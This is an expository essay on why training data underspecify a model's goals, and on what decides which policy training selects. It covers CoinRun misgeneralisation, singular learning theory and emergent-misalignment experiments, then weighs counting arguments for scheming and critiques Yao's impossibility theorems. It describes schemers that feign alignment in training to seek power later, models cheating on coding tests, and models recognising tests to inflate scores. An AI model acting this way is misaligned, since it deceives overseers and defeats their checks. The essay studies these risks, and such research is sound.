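*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the term underspecification for training data that don't single out one solution. Some networks that fit such data solve the problem in different ways, so they behave differently on new kinds of input. Testing on more data of the same kind as the training data doesn't reveal the difference, because the networks agree on those too.

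The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the end, so going to the coin and going to the end of the level were the same thing. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. It could still play the game well, and it had never received a wrong reward in training.

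*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) formally describes such cases. Its training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best available in each state it visits in training. For CoinRun, the set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. If one training level had the coin in the middle, the set could not include both, because their best actions would differ in that level.

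The definition applies to agents that have learned a goal, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned one. A policy needn't come from a goal, but a goal conveniently summarizes what a policy will do in new states. For simplicity, they also assume that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random. Counting arguments for misalignment rest on similar assumptions. The uniform assumption is doubtful because training has inductive biases, which make it favor some goals over others.

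### Where the bias comes from

A made-up model with two weights shows how the bias can arise. Suppose an agent gives every square in a level a score and walks to the square with the highest one. The score is

$$a\,c + b\,e,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the square holds the coin and $e$ is 1 if it is the end of the level. Both are 0 otherwise. In training, the coin is always at the end, and the correct score is 1 for that square and 0 for every other. Any weights with $a + b = 1$ fit perfectly. Once the coin is somewhere else, its square scores $a$ and the end scores $b$, so the agent goes to the coin only if $a$ is larger.

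The starting point can decide whether $a$ or $b$ ends up larger. Since $c$ and $e$ are equal on every training square, gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so any initial difference between them remains. A model that starts at $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0$ ends at 0.7 and 0.3, and goes to the coin. If the two starting values are swapped, it goes to the end.

The architecture matters because it determines how strongly the network responds to each input feature. Suppose the end of the level enters the sum as 10 instead of 1, a crude stand-in for a network that responds more to a large wall than to a small coin. The slope for $b$ is then ten times as steep, and each unit of $b$ also adds ten times as much to the sum. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives the end a score of 0.99 and the coin 0.01.

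Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, would give a different result from the same start. It rescales the steps for each weight, so here both weights would move by equal amounts. The end would score 0.91 and the coin 0.09.

The order of the data can also affect which policy the model learns. Suppose the model has the original inputs and both weights start at zero, but the developer adds levels where the coin is away from the end and labels only the coin's square. If the model trains on these new levels first, it learns $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which also fits the old levels. If it trains on the old levels first, both weights reach 0.5, and the new levels then raise $a$ to 1 and leave $b$ at 0.5. Alternating between the two sets for long enough would lead to $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ whichever came first.

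In a real network, nobody can work out these effects by hand. But one influence, the complexity of a solution, has a general theory.

### Weighing fit against complexity

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed singular learning theory over more than two decades. Most of its results concern Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the parameters (the prior) and reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data, which gives new probabilities (the posterior). Gradient descent instead adjusts a single network step by step to reduce its loss.

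Consider a small region of parameter settings around one solution. Its posterior probability after $n$ examples is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$, the free energy, is approximately

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $L$ is the solution's average loss on the examples, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

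The first term comes from the fit. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct outputs, a setting with average loss $L$ gives the whole data set of $n$ examples a probability of $e^{-nL}$.

The second term comes from the size of the region that fits well. After $n$ examples, a setting whose average loss exceeds the solution's by much more than $1/n$ has lost nearly all its posterior weight. The remaining volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm gives the term $\lambda \log n$. With a single parameter $w$ and an excess loss of $w^2$, the excess stays below $1/n$ as long as $w$ is within $n^{-1/2}$ of zero, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the excess loss is $w^4$, the limit is $n^{-1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. With 10,000 examples, $w$ can be up to 0.01 from zero in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

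The parameters of a solution with a low $\lambda$ can therefore vary a good deal without making the fit much worse. The solution is simple in this sense, which needn't match how easily a person could describe the policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ also depends on the distribution of the data.

They compare a simple misaligned solution with a complex aligned one. To put made-up numbers on this, let the aligned policy have $\lambda = 50$ and the simpler one $\lambda = 20$, and let the simpler policy's loss be higher by 0.001. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the aligned policy is then

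$$0.001\,n - 30 \log n.$$

This is zero when $n/\log n = 30{,}000$, which happens near $n = 386{,}000$.

| Examples | Log-odds for the aligned policy | More probable policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −245 | Simpler, overwhelmingly |
| 382,000 | −3.6 | Simpler, by about 36 to 1 |
| 390,000 | +3.8 | Aligned, by about 44 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | +586 | Aligned, overwhelmingly |

The switch is abrupt, although the smaller terms that the formula leaves out could move it.

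If both policies fit the data equally well, the first term is zero and the log-odds are $-30 \log n$. More data of the same kind will never tip the odds in favour of the more complex policy, because each doubling of the data multiplies the odds in favour of the simpler one by $2^{30}$, or about a billion.

The developer has to add separating examples, meaning ones on which the simpler policy does badly. Suppose each one adds one extra unit to that policy's loss, and the values of $\lambda$ stay the same. If one example in a thousand is separating, the switch happens at about 386,000 examples, of which 386 are separating. If one in a hundred is, the switch happens at about 31,000 examples, of which 310 are separating. If all of them are, about 150 are enough. The number of separating examples needed varies far less than the size of the data set.

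### Whether the simpler policy is the misaligned one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think that this trade-off will often work against alignment. Following human values may require a network to represent many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions, whereas a shortcut that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler. They imagine a developer who writes thousands of pages of specifications that together specify one way of behaving. Even if that behaviour has the lowest possible loss, a finite amount of training may produce a simplified version of it.

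The argument depends on the values of $\lambda$ for aligned and misaligned policies in a large model, but includes no measurements of them. Simplicity could also favour alignment, since an assistant that never reveals the database key does not have to represent an exception.

The simpler solution can also be the better one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) with transformers that could either learn a general method or memorise the cases they trained on. The general method had the lower estimated $\lambda$. During training, the transformers first approached the general method and then moved on to memorisation.

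### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

A Bayesian learner takes every parameter setting into account, while gradient descent follows a single path and may never come near the most probable region. In the factory's controller, for instance, gradient descent left the stop button's weight at its starting value, where a Bayesian learner would have assigned probability to a range of values. The figure of 386,000 examples is therefore not a forecast for a real training run.

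*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) calls the exact relationship between the two an open challenge. The paper extends the free-energy formula to reinforcement learning, where $n$ counts trajectories and regret replaces the loss. Regret is the gap between a policy's expected return and the best possible return. The proof needs a condition that holds, for example, when the environment involves no chance and the network can represent an optimal policy. For solutions that are only locally best, the proof needs another condition, which must be checked case by case.

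They then asked whether ordinary policy-gradient training behaves similarly. If it does, regret should stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and $\lambda$ should rise at each drop.

The test was a game in which a mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random place in the rest. Early in a typical training run, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later in training, it headed for the corner and passed through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese.

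Elliott and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ in 25 runs with random placement in 60% of episodes. The average estimate was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The rises came with sudden drops in regret. If a developer had stopped one of their runs at about checkpoint 2,000, the mouse would have gone to the corner and found the cheese only if it was on the way.

The developer chooses the share of episodes with random cheese placement, and this share strongly affects which policy training selects. Earlier work on the same game found that a mouse trained only with cheese in the corner keeps going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. With random placement in every episode, nothing favours the corner, and the corner-seeking phases don't appear. At intermediate shares, training can stay with a corner-seeking policy for a long time before leaving it. The discount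 factor also had an effect. At 0.99, with 60% or 70% random placement, the mouse skipped the second phase.

These results match the theory's qualitative predictions but don't test its formula for when the switch occurs, because nobody knows how to convert training steps into $n$. Elliott and colleagues also chose the settings for the 25 runs because those settings most often produced two transitions. The runs used a small grid, which is very unlike a language model, and the evidence for language models is of a different kind.

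### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

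The training data again underspecify the policy. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless fits them, and so does a model that is harmful in general, because the data contain no questions unrelated to code that could distinguish the two.

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) argues that training favours the general solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to achieve than the narrow one, judging by efficiency and stability. Adding a KL penalty for changing a model's answers to unrelated prompts can push it towards a narrow solution. The penalty supplies information that the narrow data lack about where the new behaviour should stop.

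Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution by changing only the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the step size varies during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice under several schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also behaved better. A large difference in behaviour within such a pair would suggest that the two runs had found different solutions.

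With 24 test questions, the largest differences were 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or 320 questions from larger test sets, they were about 1.5 to 4 points, so most of the difference on the 24 questions was probably noise. Runs with lower training loss were generally more misaligned.

This search is only weak evidence that the general solution is easy to find, because it used one model and one data set and varied only the schedule. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions that are all broadly misaligned. A narrow solution could still exist that these schedules don't reach.

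The starting model partly influences where the harm appears. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the pretrained model before any safety training. On their two larger sets of questions, the fine-tuned and pretrained models' scores correlated across questions at about 0.3 on average. The models' internal activity on a prompt before the harmful fine-tuning also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. The remaining variation has to come from other sources, including the fine-tuning data.

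### How far the misalignment spreads

The choice between a narrow and a general solution may be too simple. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the harm spreads by degrees from the training data. They measured how far each prompt's activations (the numbers the original model produces internally when it reads the prompt) were from the average for the training prompts. A second model then rated how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were.

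Across 12 combinations of model and data set, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. A value of −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose. The original models showed almost no such relationship. But Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the strongest correlation. Both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would be for single prompts.

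The form of the data matters as well as its content. When Li and colleagues presented the same material as code instead of ordinary advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. One possible reason is that most test questions are more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

Emergent misalignment may not all come from one direction in a model's activations. In one model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, 4.48% of the answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction cut the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

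A popular explanation is that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. The instructed models showed no consistent link between distance and harm. Their correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so the average of −0.08 doesn't describe any of them well. The comparison is good evidence against a switch that affects every prompt alike, but features associated with a persona could still contribute to the harm.

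*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested. It also reports that misalignment scores for identical outputs can change substantially depending on the judge or the threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

### Long answers and safe answers

Earlier studies suggested that a little good data could repair a broadly misaligned model, which would make such misalignment less worrying. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw the same result in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

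The safe answers in the original data, however, were much longer than the risky ones, just as the coin in CoinRun was also at the end of the level. A developer who checked only the content would have missed the difference in length. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the realigned model again, and most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared. The study mainly used one model and financial advice, although Rao and colleagues saw similar trends with medical advice.

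Elliott and colleagues describe a related problem with reward models trained on people's preferences. Such a model may learn to score longer answers higher, because length is simpler to represent than quality and predicts the preferences in the data nearly as well. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the mistake.

### Training on stories about AI

Developers might also try to set the bias before the main work of post-training. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made its behaviour more misaligned, and that documents about aligned AI had the opposite effect. If this effect lasted through later training, developers could choose a starting point from which the aligned policy is easier to reach than a misaligned one.

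OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a larger test. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the aligned action, and another on 230,000 in which they choose the misaligned one. The third skipped this stage, known as midtraining. All three then had the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. None received safety training, because it could have masked or amplified the effect of the documents.

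As expected, the model trained on aligned examples did best of the three on multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, and the model trained on misaligned examples did worst. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on questions slightly less similar to the documents.

In ordinary conversations, that order did not hold. The two midtrained models did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model with no midtraining. The aligned documents gave the better result on a test of blackmail, and the misaligned documents gave the better result on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. OpenAI raises the possibility that both sets of documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whichever action the fictional AI chose.

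Average scores didn't differ significantly on agentic tasks, such as coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating. On tests unlike the training documents, additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the choice of documents. Scores on all the conversational tests except blackmail improved as this reinforcement learning continued, even though the rewards were for reasoning tasks.

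OpenAI calls the results preliminary. The documents totalled about 340 million tokens, less than 0.01% of even a 5-trillion-token pretraining run, and the effect might last longer if the model trained on more of them or trained on them earlier. They were all fictional scenarios, and other material might work better. Reading many such scenarios may also make a model quicker to recognise a test, which would raise its scores without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

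Two differences in the experiments may explain why these findings contrast with emergent misalignment, where a few thousand examples can change a model's answers on many topics. Those examples train the model's own responses, while the documents in OpenAI's study were about other AI systems. Researchers also usually test for emergent misalignment straight after training on the examples, while a great deal of training followed the documents in OpenAI's study. Which difference matters more is unknown, since neither group of experiments varied them separately.

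### Choosing the bias deliberately

The most dependable way to influence which policy training selects is to add data on which the unwanted policies fail, so that they no longer fit. Random placement of the cheese did this for the mouse, and a single labelled example did it for the factory. The developer has to know or guess in which situations the policies behave differently. Some of these situations are easy to think of once someone notices that two features always occur together. Rao and colleagues, for example, could match the length of the answers as soon as they saw the difference. Penalising changes to a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts is useful when its original behaviour on those prompts was acceptable.

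Developers have much cruder control over the bias itself. They can expect training on harmful advice to affect similar prompts more than distant ones, and the format of the advice to make a difference. Learning schedules and documents about AI have so far had small or inconsistent effects away from the training data. Elliott and colleagues point to a proposed technique called patterning, which would use estimates of how the data shape the loss landscape to steer training towards chosen behaviour. Patterning would give developers the direct control they now lack, but Elliott and colleagues don't test it in their experiments.

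For worst-case specifications, a good forecast of average behaviour isn't enough. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight test questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged. Depending on the tokens, the harmfulness of a fine-tuned model's answers to the same question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, on average across the questions. Distance from the training data hardly predicted these changes. A more detailed predictor did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but they had to fit it to the harmfulness scores of the already trained model.

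## Whether aligned policies are too rare to be found

A forecast based on simplicity requires knowing which of the competing policies is simpler. Two broader arguments for pessimism don't need that comparison. Their shared premise is that aligned policies are extremely rare, and their conclusion is that training will almost certainly miss them. The first is based on the number of goals a model could end up with. The second is based on how much of the space of possible parameter settings is filled by safe ones.

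### Counting goals

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, describes the general form of a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from the space will probably be an X. When the argument is applied to AI, the space contains every goal a superintelligent system might have, and only a tiny fraction of those goals are compatible with human survival.

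Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, counts only the goals that would earn high reward in training. He calls a model a schemer if it does well in training as a way of gaining power later. His argument has four steps:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If the developer rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
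2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal. It could want as many paperclips as possible, or staples, or happiness, because doing well in training would serve each of these.
3. So more of the possible models with high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he gives more weight to a "hazy" one, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a reason to think training would avoid them all, we should take the possibility seriously. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, given a model that pursues goals and understands its own situation.

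The second step assumes that playing along in training protects the model's goal, which Carlsmith himself doubts because the goal could drift anyway. He imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps altering his brain to make him stack better. He might well end up preferring a different charity, or obsessed with bricks. Nothing in training holds a schemer's particular goal in place either, since every goal that motivates scheming leads to the same behaviour there.

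The step from numbers to probabilities needs a further assumption. Let $N_m$ and $N_a$ be the numbers of misaligned and aligned goals that fit the training, and let $q_m$ and $q_a$ be the average probabilities that training returns any particular one of each. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{misaligned})}{\Pr(\text{aligned})} = \frac{N_m}{N_a} \times \frac{q_m}{q_a}.$$

The strict argument gives the ratio of misaligned to aligned goals, but treats training as roughly equally likely to find any given goal of either kind. If misaligned goals are a million times as numerous, but each is a billion times less likely to be found than each aligned goal, training still returns an aligned goal 99.9% of the time.

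### The same argument applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network that works on new data has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorised its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are far more functions of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should produce one of them.

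Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training data has more than 430 million digits. Their software couldn't compute the share of these functions that get over half the remaining problems right. Calculated with logarithms, it is roughly one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

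Networks can represent bad solutions. Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training data while doing badly on other data. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new examples. Many had parameters close to those that ordinary gradient descent finds. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, although nearby solutions had less than 53%.

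Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If each individual goal counts as one outcome, schemers are overwhelmingly likely, but if the only two outcomes are schemer and non-schemer, the odds are even.

They also doubt that a model stores its goal in a separate place, which a count of goals seems to presuppose. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many surgical plans with a language model and picks the one that a second model rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans, it would probably pick one that the second model rates wrongly, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It wouldn't start plotting against lawyers. But this example shows only that a scoring component's objective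 needn't become the whole system's goal. Carlsmith answers that people do act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a ticket to New York to go there, and that future AI systems may too.

### Weighing the possibilities

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had made a basic mathematical mistake about simplicity and counting. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* explained that simpler functions have more parameter settings that compute them. Counting settings therefore gives simple functions more weight than counting functions does.

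A hypothetical example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a learner picks programs by tossing a coin for each bit, so that a program with $k$ essential bits has probability $2^{-k}$. An adding program needs 1,000 bits, while a program that looks up its answers in a table needs only 100, with the table's contents left to chance. Before training, the learner is $2^{900}$ times as likely to pick some lookup table as the adding program. But only one in 19,999 of the remaining tables fits each new training example, so each example provides about 14.3 bits of evidence against the tables. After 63 examples the odds are even, and after 992 they favour addition by more than $2^{13{,}000}$ to 1. The weighted count therefore implies that the learner will generalise.

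Suppose a scheming program consists of 300 bits of planning instructions followed by a blank space for a goal, which random bits fill in. Suppose an honest, helpful program needs 310 bits. The schemer is then $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as likely. If the honest program needed only 290 bits, it would be about a thousand times as likely as the schemer. Training examples don't change these odds, because both programs give the right answers.

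The number of goals that could fill the blank cancels out of the calculation, because a longer blank allows more goals but makes each one less probable by the same factor. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion describes the counting and simplicity arguments as two sides of the same coin because "the goal is" takes fewer words than "the goal is helpfulness".

So the dispute depends on whether the extra reasoning that scheming requires is a bigger disadvantage than the extra complexity of a specific honest goal. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate. If a model already has $2^{50}$ concepts, about 50 bits are enough to pick out one of them as its goal, so an aligned goal should add very little complexity to a network with a trillion parameters. If a schemer uses ten of the 10,000 steps it can perform in sequence to decide to play along, that takes 0.1% of its available computation. Carlsmith thinks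 this disadvantage is probably larger than the advantage of a simpler goal, though he calls the estimate a toy calculation. The extra reasoning also matters only if training penalises slow reasoning. Program length, the measure in the coin-tossing example, does not include running time.

### Right answers and motives

A schemer is harder to detect than a memorising network, which weakens the comparison with addition. A network that has only memorised sums gets new sums wrong, so testing it on them reveals the problem, but a schemer gets them right for as long as it expects that to serve its goal. The success of neural networks on new data is good evidence that training favours general rules over arbitrary ones, but much weaker evidence about why a capable model follows the rules.

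In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Carlsmith similarly argues that a counting argument can fail in one case and still be reasonable in another. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It is reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. The city also has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, so one might have guessed that Bob went to the cinema last week, when in fact he played golf. That mistake hardly changes the guess about the restaurant. To rule out schemers, one would have to identify the property that makes training prefer networks that generalise and show that schemers lack it. A schemer may have the same goal during and after training, and in that respect it generalises well.

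For models that can't scheme, the comparison with addition is much stronger. A participant in the LessWrong discussion notes that the CoinRun agent stopped ignoring the coin once developers randomised its position in about 2% of training episodes, even though countless strange policies would also have fitted those episodes. Another answers that far more of the probable solutions generalise badly than well, even after weighting by the bias of training. The first asks why the same reasoning doesn't rule out chatbots, which can follow instructions in other languages after training on instructions in English. One defender of the counting argument concedes that it provides negligible evidence if scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

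More recent versions of the dispute mostly depend on the same assumption about selection. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems would pursue unintended things because there are many ways to perform well in training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they support their thesis with an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist argument that working proteins are too small a share of all possible proteins to have arisen by chance. Neither evolution nor gradient descent draws at random from all the possibilities. But natural selection favours traits that affect survival, just as training favours behaviour that affects the reward, so this reply doesn't cover motives that make no difference to the reward.

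Matthew Barnett, another commenter on the essay, agrees that the strict argument is very weak and considers the hazy one weak evidence, but he rejects Belrose and Pope's estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is 0.1% or less. He thinks scheming is more likely to arise because developers accidentally reward it. That would be a problem with the training signal, and it could happen regardless of how many scheming goals there were.

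### Safe settings with no volume

Yao's argument in *The Alignment Trap* concerns volume. A set has measure zero if it has no volume in the space that contains it (length on a line, area in a plane). A single point on a line has measure zero, and so does a curve in a plane. A point drawn at random from a smooth probability distribution over the space has zero probability of landing in such a set.

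The first theorem states that the safe parameter settings of a ReLU network have measure zero, even when safety requires a margin. The margin $M(w)$ is the smallest distance from any possible input to the boundary where the network with parameters $w$ starts to behave unsafely. A network is safe if $M(w)$ is at least some number $\varepsilon$. Yao argues that changing the parameters slightly in the right direction reduces the margin, so every safe setting has unsafe ones arbitrarily close to it. From this, Yao concludes that the safe settings have no volume.

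The proof fails. Yao assumes that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so if one network has a margin of $2\varepsilon$, all sufficiently small changes to its parameters leave the margin above $\varepsilon$. The safe networks around it therefore fill a region with positive volume. Even if every safe network had unsafe neighbours, that wouldn't show that the safe networks have zero volume. For example, every interval on the number line contains fractions, but the numbers that aren't fractions still account for its entire length.

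The factory's controller is a counterexample to the general claim that safe settings have no volume. With both button weights at 1, the stop weight at −5 and the constant at −1.5, the machine runs if and only if both buttons are down and the stop is off. Changing any or all of these four numbers by up to 0.1 leaves every output the same. The settings in that range fill a four-dimensional cube with a volume of $0.2^4$, or 0.0016, and they all compute the policy the factory wants.

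Yao's simulation also conflicts with the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of causing harm below the safety threshold of 0.01. Yao presents this as support for the measure-zero results, but if safe policies had measure zero in the sampled space, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. At a rate of 0.372%, a developer who could recognise a safe policy would need only about 1,240 random draws for a 99% chance of finding one, without any training.

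### Getting close without arriving

The second theorem concerns the path that the parameters follow during training. It assumes that the safe set has a dimension below $n-1$, where $n$ is the number of parameters, and that the starting parameters come from a smooth distribution. It also assumes that, for almost every starting point outside the safe set, the path never enters that set. Yao concludes from these assumptions that the probability of training ever reaching the safe set is zero.

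The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Yao justifies it by pointing out that a typical curve misses a sufficiently thin set, as a ball thrown across a room will almost certainly miss any particular point. The first assumption doesn't follow from the earlier theorem, even if that theorem were true. A wall has no volume, but the ball can easily hit it because its dimension is only one less than the room's. Yao therefore needs the safe set to be thinner than a wall, which is an additional assumption about the specification. A condition such as "keep this number below 5" normally doesn't reduce the dimension, while an exact equation normally reduces it by one.

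The theorem nevertheless holds for gradient flow, an idealised kind of training in which the parameters move downhill continuously instead of in steps. If the slope is smooth, the flow over any finite time is reversible, and running it backwards from a thin enough set covers no volume. Almost no starting point therefore leads into the set in finite time, though a path can still get arbitrarily close to it.

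Take the loss $w^2$, whose minimum is the single point $w = 0$. Gradient flow follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -2w, \qquad w(t) = w_0 e^{-2t},$$

so starting from a positive $w_0$ it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum after time

$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{w_0}{\varepsilon}.$$

From $w_0 = 1$, the path comes within a thousandth of zero after about 3.5 units of time and within a millionth after about 6.9, but it never reaches zero exactly. Ordinary gradient descent can reach zero because its steps needn't be reversible. With a step size of 0.5, it gets there in one step from any starting point.

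More parameters don't make this harder. If the loss is the sum of the squares of a million parameters, its minimum is again a single point. With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent halves every parameter at each step, so it gets about a million times closer to that point in 20 steps. Yao estimates that finding the safe set of a network with a million parameters would take about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ samples, because the samples would have to fill the space. Such a calculation of volume leaves out the slope, and training succeeds in this example because the slope points towards the target.

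The settings that fit a set of numerical examples exactly also typically have measure zero, and training routinely gets close to them. If the theorem ruled out successful training, it would therefore rule out learning almost anything. An obstacle to alignment would have to come from the direction in which the loss slopes. If the loss doesn't depend on whether the policy is safe, as with the factory's stop weight, nothing steers gradient descent toward the safe set, however large it is.

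### Safety with a tolerance

If the specification allows a small error, training only has to get close to a perfectly safe policy. Yao claims that the impossibility still holds in this case. Let $S_\varepsilon$ be the set of parameter settings with a safety loss of at most $\varepsilon$. According to the theorem, if the perfectly safe set $S_0$ has measure zero and certain conditions hold, then $S_\varepsilon$ also has measure zero for every positive $\varepsilon$.

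The proof uses a tolerance $\delta$ smaller than $\varepsilon$, for which $S_\delta$ is said to have measure zero, and the inclusion $S_\varepsilon \subseteq S_\delta$, which is backwards. Every setting with a loss of at most $\delta$ also has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, so the correct inclusion is $S_\delta \subseteq S_\varepsilon$, and the size of $S_\delta$ doesn't limit the size of $S_\varepsilon$. With the loss $w^2$, the set $S_0$ is a single point, but $S_\varepsilon$ is an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and no positive $\delta$ gives a set of measure zero.

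Yao also assumes that the safety loss is continuous, which usually leads to the opposite conclusion. If the parameters can vary freely and some setting has a loss strictly below $\varepsilon$, then all settings close enough to it also do, so $S_\varepsilon$ has positive volume. For a model whose probabilities vary continuously with its parameters, this argument applies to a limit of one in a billion on the chance of revealing a key, at least if there are finitely many possible messages.

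Allowing a small error may not make compliant policies less rare if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $w$, and the specification requires the answer to be within 0.1 of three times the input for every number. Only $w = 3$ complies, because any error in $w$ makes the answer too inaccurate for a big enough input. If inputs only go up to 1,000, any $w$ within 0.0001 of 3 complies. Training on the example 2 → 6 with a step size of 0.05 moves $w$ from 1 into this range in 20 steps. The measure-zero argument therefore has some force against worst-case guarantees over an unlimited range.

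The same error about tolerance undermines Yao's statistical argument. Yao is right that a learner who starts with a smooth spread of probabilities over parameters can't use finite data to put any probability on a safe set of measure zero. But Yao then assumes that every policy outside the set has at least some fixed amount of risk. With a continuous loss, policies close to the safe set can have risks arbitrarily close to zero, and the learner can use finite data to concentrate probability on those policies.

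### A tiny share of all functions

Another of Yao's theorems states that perfectly safe policies are a doubly exponentially small share of all policies. If exactly one of the $2^{2^m}$ yes-or-no functions of $m$ bits is safe, its share is $2^{-2^m}$, or about one in $10^{308}$ for ten bits.

Most specifications accept more than one function, as the factory's accepts 16 of 256, but the compliant share still shrinks extremely fast as the number of inputs grows if the specification fixes the answer on half of them. The problem with the calculation is that it has no connection to training. For a threshold unit, 11 labelled examples are enough to single out the rule "answer yes only if all ten bits are 1". These are the input with ten ones and the ten inputs with a single zero. Yet this rule is also one function among $2^{1024}$, so Yao's reasoning would wrongly imply that nobody could train a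 unit to compute it.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), also by Yao, similarly infers what useful networks must be like from what almost all functions or randomly chosen networks are like. Training doesn't choose networks at random, so this inference needs separate support.

Yao offers several other arguments in *The Alignment Trap*, and they have similar gaps:

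- Teaching a rule supposedly requires examples from every context, which nobody could list without already knowing the whole rule. But the addition network learned from 992 problems out of 100 million.
- Learning about a one-in-a-million disaster supposedly takes over a million real-world samples. This is true of a developer who waits for disasters to happen, but the factory's developer could simply write down what the machine should do when someone presses the stop.
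- Safety rules supposedly contain too much information for any network to store. Yao gives no estimate of the amount, and the example of a unique safe function in the doubly exponential theorem is the one that always outputs 0, which takes almost no information to describe.
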